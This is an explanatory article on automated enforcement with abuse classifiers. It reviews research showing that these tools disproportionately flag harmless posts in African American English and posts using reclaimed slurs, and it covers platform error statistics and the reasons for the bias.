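# Automated enforcement with abuse classifiers and its false positives against minority speakers

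## What is an abuse classifier, and how does its score lead to a removal or a ban?

An abuse classifier is a program that scores or labels text for hate speech, harassment, or offensive or toxic language. Social media companies run these programs on more posts, comments and captions than their moderators could read. Based on the results, they remove posts, keep them out of recommendations, and suspend or close accounts. When a company does this without a person deciding first, it is called automated enforcement.

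Classifiers miss some abuse and flag some harmless posts. Since 2019, researchers have found that classifiers flag harmless posts in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, more often than comparable posts by other people. They have found much the same for posts in which members of minorities use a slur in a friendly way among themselves. A wrong flag does the author little harm if a moderator reads the post and clears it, but considerably more if the platform has already deleted the post and recorded a violation against the author.

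### From a post to a penalty

In an invented example, a woman uploads a video of her sister dancing, with the caption "She be killing it every damn time, I'm dead," which she means as praise. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general under a law on moderation disclosures, makes it fairly clear what TikTok would do with the post.

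TikTok's software scans an upload's keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio before anyone but the uploader can see it. The video goes live unless the scan finds a possible violation, in which case the system either sends it to a human moderator or, given "a high degree of confidence", removes it at once. TikTok reports that in 2024 over 96% of the content its automated systems removed for breaking the rules came down before it had any views.

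Confidence here normally means a score, often between 0 and 1, and the platform picks a threshold above which it acts. Suppose the caption scores 0.82. If the platform automatically removes posts that score 0.9 or higher and sends others above 0.6 to a moderator, a person will look at the video. If it instead removes posts that score 0.8 or higher, it will remove the video automatically. TikTok gives no numbers in its filing. Researchers who test classifiers from outside have to choose their own thresholds. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 0.7 for one tool and 0.5 for another. Lowering a threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless posts.

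Sending the video to a moderator is triage, which means using a classifier only to choose which posts a person reviews. Platforms can also use triage to shorten the review queue. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was using language models to remove posts from the queue when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Under triage, a false alarm takes up the moderator's time and delays the post, provided the moderator recognises the caption as praise. TikTok says it uses automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, "such as nudity or youth safety", and lists hate speech and harassment among the subjects that need a person to understand the context. By that account a moderator should see the caption, though TikTok gives nudity and youth safety only as examples of what it removes automatically.

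Removal is one of several penalties. TikTok can leave a video up but bar it from the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, and make it harder to find in search. Hate speech is one of the grounds for this. TikTok can also issue a warning, suspend features such as direct messages, or ban the account for severe or repeated violations. Many platforms record violations as strikes, and enough strikes lead to the restriction or loss of an account. A strike for a misread caption therefore still counts against its author when the platform reviews a later post.

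The author should then receive a notice. The European Union's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for each such decision and to file it in a public database. One entry from May 2026, in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), concerns a TikTok post removed under the rule on harassment and bullying. In the field for the facts behind the decision, TikTok entered only that somebody had reported the post. The database holds no copies of the posts, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci point out in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) that its entries cannot be traced back to a particular post or user. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to check whether a removed post was harmless.

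The last step is the appeal, which at TikTok goes to a human moderator. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels since the Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. That share doesn't show how often removals in general are wrong, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a case, and many people with a case never appeal.

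### Counting the mistakes

Arguments about these errors often go wrong because people calculate error rates with different denominators. The table below uses 100 invented posts, 20 of them abusive, and a classifier that flags 23 posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 15 | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 8 (false positives) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

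A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier labels abusive, and a false negative is an abusive post that it misses. The base rate is the share of all posts that are abusive, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 15 of 23, or about 65%. Real base rates are far lower than 20%, which makes precision much lower even with the same classifier.

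The false positive rate is the natural measure for comparing groups of speakers, because it expresses the risk that a person who posts nothing abusive will be flagged anyway. Platforms tend to publish precision instead, which is the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put global precision at the end of June 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve hit a post that broke no rule. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave a much smaller error figure: of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter, the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1%. The two figures are compatible because removals are a tiny part of everything people post, so even a large number of wrongful removals is a small percentage of all content.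 For example, 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. In the same report, Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff calculate the company's precision figure by taking a sample of the posts it has acted on and labelling each one again under its rules, sometimes with two people on the same post and a third to break ties. The figure covers decisions by human reviewers as well as by software, so it does not isolate the classifier's precision. If the labellers misread a post in the same way as the classifier did, they count its removal as correct. The global average could also stay at 91% while precision was much lower for one group of speakers than for another.

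Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the least helpful of these measures. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that eight large platforms reported to the EU for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of user content and a recall (the share of violating posts that the system catches) of 0.15%. If both numbers describe the same set of posts, at most about 1% of those posts were violations, so a system that flags almost nothing would be right almost all the time.

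### African American English and reclaimed slurs

Many African Americans speak African American English (AAE), which some researchers call African American Vernacular English, though many do not, and some other people do. Like any variety of English, it has grammatical rules, which linguists have documented since the 1960s. The invented caption uses one of them. "She be killing it" means that she does so regularly, while "she killing it", with no form of "to be", means that she is doing so now, and swapping the two is a mistake in AAE. Writers online often spell words as they pronounce them, such as "finna" ("about to"). Some words that are rude or hostile in other varieties are ordinary in AAE. For example, many Black speakers use a form of the n-word ending in -a as a casual word for a friend, or for any man.

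That last example is also a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense. Gay men have done this with the f-word, and women with the b-word. People still use these words as insults, so the same sentence can be affectionate from one writer and an attack from another. Chance and Chang use a collection of 300 posts, 100 for each of these three slurs, and at least five people from the relevant community judged each post. For the question about reclamation, the judges had to suppose that the author belonged to the group, because the words alone often do not show whether a slur is reclaimed. A classifier usually receives only the words. The platform may know a good deal about the account, but it seldom has a reliable record of the author's race or sexuality, and many users would object if it tried to compile one.

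### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest tool is a list of banned words. Software checks each post against the list and flags any match. This is cheap to run and predictable, but it treats a threat, a quotation and a greeting alike if they contain the same word. Platforms still use such lists. TikTok says its text detection uses keyword lists as a foundation for finding variants of forbidden wording.

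Trained classifiers came next. People label many posts as abusive or not, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its output matches their labels as closely as possible. The classifier can then score posts that nobody has labelled. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of any text a website or researcher sends it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. The project's page, Jigsaw's *Research*, mentions a public contest that drew on about 2 million reader comments from a single commenting platform. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

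Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The company says that AI has advanced and that there is "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". A good part of the published evidence on dialect errors concerns Perspective, because outsiders could test it with any sentences they liked, which they cannot do with a platform's internal classifier. From January 2027, nobody outside Google will be able to rerun those tests.

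The newest tools are large language models, which take as input the post and a written policy stating what the platform forbids. The platform can change the rule by rewriting the policy, without gathering new labels or retraining the model. Some of these models are general-purpose, while others, called guard models, are trained specifically to label text as safe or harmful. Chance and Chang describe several. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 categories of hazard, and its category for hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of sensitive personal characteristics. They argue that this wording, read faithfully, does not cover friendly in-group use of a slur. Google's ShieldGemma computes the probability that the answer to "does this text break the policy?" is yes, and the usual cut-off is 0.5, so a written policy can still be enforced through a score and a threshold.

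### How much enforcement runs without people

In January 2025 Meta said that it would scale back its automated scanning for every type of violation, which its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, blamed for "too many mistakes". It kept automated detection for severe violations such as terrorism and fraud. Then, on 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI enforcement systems across its apps, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Software would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would design and evaluate the systems and keep making the highest-risk decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta did not say whether software or people would handle hate speech and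 harassment. It promised that the systems would adapt to "cultural nuance", slang and niche subcultures, in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

Meta also announced that it would reduce its use of outside moderation firms. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies whose staff have reviewed posts for Meta, and describes the new tools as built on large language models. By June, AI was handling 50% of review tasks and Meta was aiming for 90% by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. These percentages refer to tasks, although the headline refers to staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target applies to specific content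 formats. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but also that employees have complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance.

TikTok has gone further in automating removals. In the first half of 2026 it removed around 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, 64 more than in the previous count but down from 6,354 in October 2024. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded. Automated systems found and took down 178 million of those, and TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million of the 184 million. These figures cover every kind of violation, including nudity and spam,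 so the automated share for hate speech and harassment alone may well be lower.

Comparisons with other platforms are shaky because companies label automation inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements of reasons from the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although Meta described extensive automated moderation in its separate reports to the EU. X marked nearly all of its entries as free of automation, which the researchers consider implausible because the decisions came almost instantly after the posts. The EU also requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated systems by official language, but English is a single entry, with no separate figures for dialects.

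## How much more often do classifiers flag harmless posts by minority speakers?

Platforms don't publish error rates by dialect, so the figures come from researchers, who have trained their own classifiers or sent test sentences to commercial ones. Two teams published the main early measurements in 2019. Their classifiers usually flagged tweets in African American English between 1.4 and 2.7 times as often as tweets in white-aligned English. The researchers use that term for tweets whose wording resembles that of people in mostly white US neighbourhoods. When one team counted only tweets that human labellers had not marked as offensive or abusive, those in African American English were flagged more than five times as often.

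These classifiers are simple by today's standards, and the researchers built them for the studies, so no platform ever ran them. Much of the argument still relies on their results, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) begins its review of the evidence with the same two studies. How reliable the numbers are depends on how the researchers decided which tweets were in African American English and which were harmless.

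### Finding tweets in African American English

Twitter accounts seldom record their owners' race, and nobody can sort millions of tweets by dialect by hand. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used location data to build a dialect estimator, a statistical model that infers from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. Both of the 2019 studies rely on this estimator.

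The researchers started with an archive of 16 billion public tweets from 2013 and kept the 90 million whose coordinates fell within a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or with three or more hashtags, and everything by authors with at least 1,000 followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people. For each tweet, they looked up the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian shares of the block group's population, then averaged these shares over all of an author's tweets to get a "rough proxy" for the author's likely background.

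The model then sorts words into four categories, one for each census group. It goes through all 586 million words 300 times, and on each pass it draws a category for each word at random. A category's odds rise with how common the word currently is within it. They also rise with how much of the rest of the tweet is in that category, and here the author's neighbourhood counts as if it were ten extra words in the tweet:

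(n + 10c) / (N + 10)

The fraction is (n + 10c) / (N + 10), where N is the number of other words in the tweet, n is how many are currently in the category, and c is the category's share of residents where the author tweets. For an eleven-word tweet from a neighbourhood that is 30% Black, if seven of the other ten words are in the African American category, the fraction is (7 + 3) / 20, or 0.5. If none are, it is 3 / 20, or 0.15. The model multiplies this fraction by how common the remaining word is in the category, so distinctive words can outweigh the neighbourhood's demographics. The researchers chose the weight of ten themselves and considered the choice inherently difficult.

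Blodgett and colleagues built their collection of African American English from every tweet by users for whom the model put at least 80% of the words in the African American category and less than 5% in the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. The collection contained 830,000 tweets, compared with 7.3 million by white-aligned users. Later researchers kept the 80% cut-off, though some applied it to single tweets and others to users.

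People's neighbourhoods don't establish which dialect they use, so the team checked the model against features that linguists had already described. Habitual "be", as in "she be killing it", was about 12 times as common in the African American collection as in the white-aligned one. "Gon" or "gone" for the future was 14 times as common, and "done" for a completed action nearly 9 times. The team also tested 31 spellings that reflect African American pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". The model linked all but one to the African American category, and the exception, "brotha", seems to have entered general use. These results are good evidence that the model detects African American English when it is present.

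The model is less good at finding all tweets in the dialect, or a typical sample of them. It scores each tweet by its individual words and ignores their order. The three grammatical constructions were most frequent in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and became rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are very short. A cut-off of 80% on single tweets therefore favours short tweets full of distinctive words. If an abuse classifier reacts to the same words, the sample will exaggerate the gap.

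The researchers also ran a popular language identification program on the two collections. It classified 13.2% of the African American English tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Of 300 tweets that language identifiers had classified as non-English, only three were clearly in another language. This was evidence in 2016 that language software worked worse on this dialect, before anyone had measured the same problem in abuse classifiers.

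### Errors on tweets that the labellers had cleared

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for earlier projects. Thomas Davidson and others published the first in 2017, with 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the second in 2018, with almost 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues held back 15% of the tweets from training and compared the classifiers' labels for those with the workers' labels.

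The table shows how often the classifier applied a label to tweets that the workers had labelled differently. For example, of the African American English tweets in the Davidson collection that the workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier labelled 46.3% offensive.

| Training data | Label that the classifier gave wrongly | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
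| Davidson collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| | None | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African American English about five times as often as white-aligned tweets in the Davidson collection, and nearly six times as often in the Founta collection. Both classifiers also more often passed white-aligned tweets as harmless ("none") when the workers had given them another label. The rate for white-aligned tweets was 30.5% in the Founta collection, but that includes some spam, which makes up about 30% of all the tweets there that the workers labelled as something other than "none". The Davidson collection has no spam category, and the rates there were 7.9% for white-aligned tweets and 1.1% for tweets in African American English.

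Overall accuracy hid these false positives. In the Davidson collection, the classifier correctly classified 94.3% of African American English tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Its accuracy on the African American English tweets was high because the workers had labelled most of them offensive, and the classifier agreed. It got only 5.7% of these tweets wrong in total, but it wrongly labelled offensive 46.3% of those the workers had not, so tweets without the offensive label can have made up at most about 12% of the African American English tweets in the test.

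The 46.3% figure is the one people remember, but it rests on a few hundred tweets at most, and probably far fewer, because the whole test set had about 3,700. It also isn't quite the false positive rate a platform would care about. "Not offensive" includes tweets that workers marked as hate speech, about a quarter of the non-offensive tweets in the collection, and a classifier that labels hate speech "offensive" has still found abuse. The Founta result, 26.0% against 4.5%, is safer to rely on. That collection is four times as large, hateful tweets are only about 7% of those that workers didn't label abusive, and the gap is just as wide.

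A more basic problem is that the workers' labels may be wrong. Sap and colleagues had reason to suspect this, because in a separate experiment workers who learned a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. If a worker marked a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did the same, the comparison counts the classifier's label as correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers mark 40 of 100 harmless tweets in African American English offensive, and the classifier flags those 40 plus 28 of the remaining 60. The measured error rate is 28 in 60, or 47%, but the classifier has flagged 68 of the 100 harmless tweets. Workers may also have cleared tweets that really were abusive, and a classifier that caught one of those would be counted as wrong. The experiment makes the first kind of mistake more likely for African American English, which would mean that the table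 understates the problem.

### The same classifiers on everyday tweets

The Davidson and Founta collections are not a fair sample of Twitter, because their creators searched for abuse. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran their classifiers on 56 million tweets from Blodgett's data, and assigned a dialect to tweets with a dialect score above 80%. The classifier trained on the Davidson collection gave African American English tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For the classifier trained on the Founta collection, the average probabilities of being abusive were 24.6% and 11.4%. These results are the source of the often-repeated finding that African American English tweets are twice as likely to be labeled toxic.

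Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison can't show how many of the flags were wrong. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average. They state this in a footnote and add that checking it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms about profanity. The assumption seems to me a sensible starting point as a matter of fairness, but a reader who rejects it can accept every number and still deny that there is a bias.

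The most robust result in the paper doesn't use the dialect estimator. In an earlier survey, 4,132 people had reported their race and given their Twitter names, among them 3,184 white and 374 African American respondents. Across their 5.4 million tweets, the Davidson-trained classifier gave those by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for those by white respondents. The Founta-trained classifier's average probabilities of abuse were 10.8% and 7.4%. Both ratios are about 1.5. It makes sense that they are lower than the ratios for dialect, since many African Americans don't write in African American English, or do so only in some tweets. The estimator's score for a tweet correlated with the author's reported race at only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. Dialect is therefore a loose proxy for race, and "twice as likely" applies to tweets in the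 dialect, not to all tweets by African Americans.

Sap and colleagues also tested Jigsaw's Perspective in December 2018. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although in African American English the two mean much the same and the second is no insult. The pattern was far weaker on ordinary tweets. Toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.056 with African American English across 100,000 random tweets from Blodgett's data, and of 0.042 with being African American across the survey respondents' tweets. Few tweets score high enough for anyone to act on, so a tiny correlation across all tweets can coexist with a sizeable gap in how often each group's tweets are flagged. But the researchers didn't report how many tweets from each group would have passed a threshold, so their results don't show how much more often Perspective would flag African American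 users.

### Five collections, and one word at a time

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the gap was limited to one or two sets of labels. They trained a separate classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including one Davidson had helped make in 2017. Crowd workers labelled some of the datasets, while the researchers who compiled them or feminist and anti-racist activists labelled others. The classifiers were deliberately simple and used only the words and short phrases in each tweet.

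The team compared tweets by users for whom Blodgett's model put at least 80% of the words in one category, which gave 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and recorded what share of each sample the classifiers flagged.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
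| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Racism in the Waseem and Hovy collection was the only label that a classifier clearly gave more often to white-aligned tweets (0.3%) than to black-aligned ones (0.1%). Even the classifier trained on the activists' labels labeled black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

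These rates include both correct and mistaken flags, because Davidson and colleagues had no labels for the 15.6 million tweets, a limitation they acknowledged. A difference in how often the two groups write abusive tweets is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Founta's team had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, yet the classifier trained on their data labelled 17.8% of black-aligned tweets abusive. Unless the people writing these tweets are several times as abusive as the average, most of those flags are wrong, and so are most of the flags on white-aligned tweets. Davidson's team expected that if the groups did differ in racism and hate speech, there would be more of it in white-aligned tweets, because African Americans are so often its targets.

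Their second experiment addressed a narrower version of the same objection, that black-aligned authors may use certain words more often and the classifiers may have learned those words. The -a form of the n-word appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. So the team compared only tweets that contained the same word.

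Most of the gaps shrank, and several disappeared or reversed, when the comparison was limited to tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson-trained classifier labelled 57.8% of black-aligned tweets hate speech, against 64.5% of white-aligned ones. A gap in that direction is appropriate, since the word is more likely to be an insult when a white person uses it. But the same classifier labelled the black-aligned tweets offensive more often, 41.8% against 34.7%, so almost every tweet with the word got one label or the other, whoever wrote it. The Founta-trained classifier did the same. It was also 2.7 times as likely to label a tweet with the b-word hate speech if the tweet was black-aligned, 7.4% against 2.7%, but it labelled nearly all the others abusive. A platform that removed posts with either label would remove nearly everything containing these words from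 both groups, but the burden would still fall mainly on the group that uses them most, and uses them casually.

But the two words can't explain most of the original gap. The Davidson-trained classifier gave one bad label or the other to 22.2% of black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word and no tweet contained both, the difference in their use would account for only about 3.3 points. The remaining 10 or so must come from other words and phrases, some of which may be ordinary profanity. Davidson and colleagues suspected that harmless features of the dialect play a part, but they didn't examine which features their classifiers relied on. Sap and colleagues ran a similar check on the labels, dropping each word in the vocabulary in turn and testing whether African American English still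 correlated with toxic labels. It nearly always did. The exception was the label "hateful" in the Founta collection, where the correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the -a form of the n-word.

Davidson and colleagues also worried that the estimator and the classifiers may rely on the same words. If the estimator assigns authors to the black-aligned group partly because they swear in a particular way, the group will contain more swearing than African American English does in general. Sap's survey respondents provide the best check on this problem, and their ratio of 1.5 is at the lower end of the range.

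All of the evidence so far comes from Twitter. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, lists eight datasets that researchers commonly use to study bias. Researchers had tested four of them for racial bias, and all four consist of tweets.

### Drag queens and gender-queer writers

Classifiers also misread ways of writing other than African American English. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran Perspective on the tweets of prominent American drag queens and found that many of these accounts got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. They attribute this to "mock impoliteness", the habit among LGBTQ people of trading insults in fun. Linguists describe it as a way of coping with hostility, since joking insults from friends help prepare people for attacks from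 strangers.

The comparison between drag queens' and white nationalists' accounts is hard to turn into an error rate. It uses average scores for whole accounts, and an account can have a high average without having had any harmless posts removed. It also mixes two errors. Garg and colleagues adopt a common definition of toxic speech as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A white nationalist who argues politely for expelling a minority may score low on such a scale, and an affectionate insult may score high. So the drag queens' scores may be too high, the white nationalists' too low, or both.

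Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly, written by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned these into 109 templates by removing the slur, then filled each template with eight different terms in turn, from "queer" to much harsher ones. Six transgender and non-binary annotators rated the resulting posts, two to each post. They judged whether each post was harmful if the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it was harmful if the writer didn't.

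The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author was an insider and 82.4% if the author was an outsider. When they objected to an insider's post, it was usually because the author was applying the slur to someone else.

Dorn and colleagues then tested Perspective, an open classifier called Detoxify, and three language models of the time. Precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) ranged from 15% to 40% with insiders as the assumed authors, and was at least 78% with outsiders. The researchers describe the insider result as a high false positive rate, but precision is a different measure, and here it depends heavily on how many posts are harmful to begin with. A tool that flagged every post would have had a precision of about 15% for insiders and 82% for outsiders. Perspective and Detoxify received the same words in both cases and gave the same scores; only the correct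 answers changed. For classifiers that see only text, the study therefore measures how much worse they perform without information about who is speaking.

In some posts, though, the wording shows that the author belongs to the group, as in the template that says "some of us are actually really dumb". For the 464 posts where both annotators thought the wording showed an insider, Detoxify's precision was 4% and Perspective's was 8%, so more than nine in ten of their flags were wrong. Almost any tool would have had low precision here because very few of these posts were harmful, but a careful reader would not have needed extra information to clear the harmless ones.

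The language models did little better on the full set of insider posts. When they were given no information about the author, their precision was between 18% and 24%, and the choice of slur to fill the gap explained at least 19% of the variation in their scores, compared with no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

The study's design makes the tools look worse than they would on a random sample of gender-queer users' tweets. Dorn and colleagues chose their templates from tweets that Detoxify had already rated highly toxic, so its poor results partly reflect that selection, and tools that behave like it will also look worse. Six annotators are also a weak basis for deciding what a whole community finds harmful, and all those who gave their age were between 25 and 34. They agreed only 69.5% of the time on posts by outsiders, compared with 83% on posts by insiders.

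### Reclaimed slurs in test sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) avoided arguments about what counts as harmless by writing the posts themselves for *HateCheck*. After interviewing staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate, they wrote 3,728 short English test cases, each with one clear correct answer. Many come in pairs that share a word, such as the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the non-hateful "We fought hard for queer rights". At least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended answer for 99.4% of the cases they originally wrote, and the researchers threw out the rest.

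They tested two commercial tools, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained on the Davidson and Founta collections. The table gives the share of cases each got right.

| Test cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs (81 cases) | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
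| Harmless: swearing (100 cases) | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Hateful: slurs (144 cases) | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Hateful: all cases (2,563 cases) | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

All four classifiers flagged most of the reclaimed slurs, with false positive rates between 60% and 82%. None of them had trouble with swearing as such. SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful cases but still flagged four out of five reclaimed slurs. It seems to have reacted to particular words and little else.

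The averages hide large differences between words. Perspective flagged all 19 harmless sentences with the -a form of the n-word and all 32 with the two forms of the anti-gay f-word, but only 4 of the 15 with the b-word. The BERT model trained on the Davidson collection flagged every sentence with the f-word or "queer", but only 2 of the 19 with the n-word. Sap and colleagues found high error rates with the same training data, and the labels probably explain the difference. Röttger and colleagues were interested only in hate speech, so they merged Davidson's "offensive" tweets with the harmless ones before training. A classifier trained on one set of tweets can therefore look harsh or lenient towards the same word, depending on whether merely offensive posts count as violations.

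HateCheck found a related error that affects people who speak out against abuse. Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% of the sentences that quote a hateful statement to condemn it, and the two BERT models correctly classified 26.6% and 32.9%. People write this kind of sentence when they post an insult they have received to show others what happened.

Because the researchers wrote the sentences themselves, the right answers are about as certain as they can be in this field. But it also means the results are of little use for estimating how often classifiers make these errors in practice, since nobody knows how often real users write posts like these 81. A few templates with five slurs also can't represent all the ways people use reclaimed words. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a test only rules out one particular weakness.

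They are also all in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten other languages, drops the reclaimed-slur cases because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. Sabadin and colleagues find that in the wider literature, too, the best evidence that classifiers penalise a dialect comes from varieties of English.

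## Why do classifiers learn to treat a dialect as abuse?

The classifiers in the last section learned from tweets that researchers had collected and crowd workers had labelled. When the researchers searched for abuse, they also collected many ordinary tweets in African American English. The workers knew little or nothing about the authors and marked most of these tweets offensive. A classifier trained on such data tends to treat words from the dialect as signs of abuse, because doing so nearly always reproduces the workers' labels on those tweets.

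### Searching for abuse by keyword

Founta's team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At that rate, a random sample of 25,000 tweets would contain about 25 to 750 abusive ones. Labelling the rest would use up most of a project's budget, so researchers look for tweets that are likely to be abusive, often by searching for keywords.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built the dataset for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* using terms from Hatebase, a website where internet users list words and phrases they consider hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms, found 33,458 users, and downloaded their timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term, and at least three crowd workers labelled each one. By majority vote, the workers labelled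 5% as hate speech, 76% as offensive but not hateful, and 16.6% as neither. Some tweets were included only because Hatebase listed words such as "charlie" and "bird".

A sample drawn this way contains each keyword about as often as people use it, so a few common words make up most of it. In 2019, Davidson and colleagues gave this as the reason the collection has too much African American English. Their counts suggest how strong the effect can be. Among the 15.6 million tweets they studied, the -er form of the n-word, which is generally hostile, appeared in 616. The casual -a form must have appeared in about 46,000, judging by the rates they report. A search for both spellings would therefore return roughly 75 tweets with the -a form for every one with the -er form. About half of the 46,000 came from black-aligned users, who wrote only 7% of all the tweets studied.

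Founta's team used a milder version of the method. They started with a random sample and added tweets that contained a Hatebase term and had a negative tone. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) ranked the words in the Founta collection by how closely they went with the abusive label. The plural of the casual -a form still came second and the singular fifth, ahead of "idiot".

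Keyword searches can link even harmless words to abuse. Wiegand and his colleagues found that the Waseem and Hovy collection has many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and that words like "football" and "announcer" appear in it almost only in abusive tweets. They trained a classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read them, they found that at most 5% were. A skewed sample can therefore cause this error even when the labellers aren't prejudiced. It is less clear how much sampling matters compared with other choices. Garg and colleagues describe a later experiment that applied different sampling methods to the same data and found that the source of the text made more difference than the sampling method.

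### Labelling posts without knowing the speaker

Davidson and colleagues gave the workers who labelled the 2017 collection a definition of hate speech, asked them to consider the context, and warned them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. But a single tweet has little context, and the team suspected that some workers had skimmed. In one tweet, a user asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", a reference to the American football team's old name. The workers labelled it hate speech, although the user was objecting to the slur.

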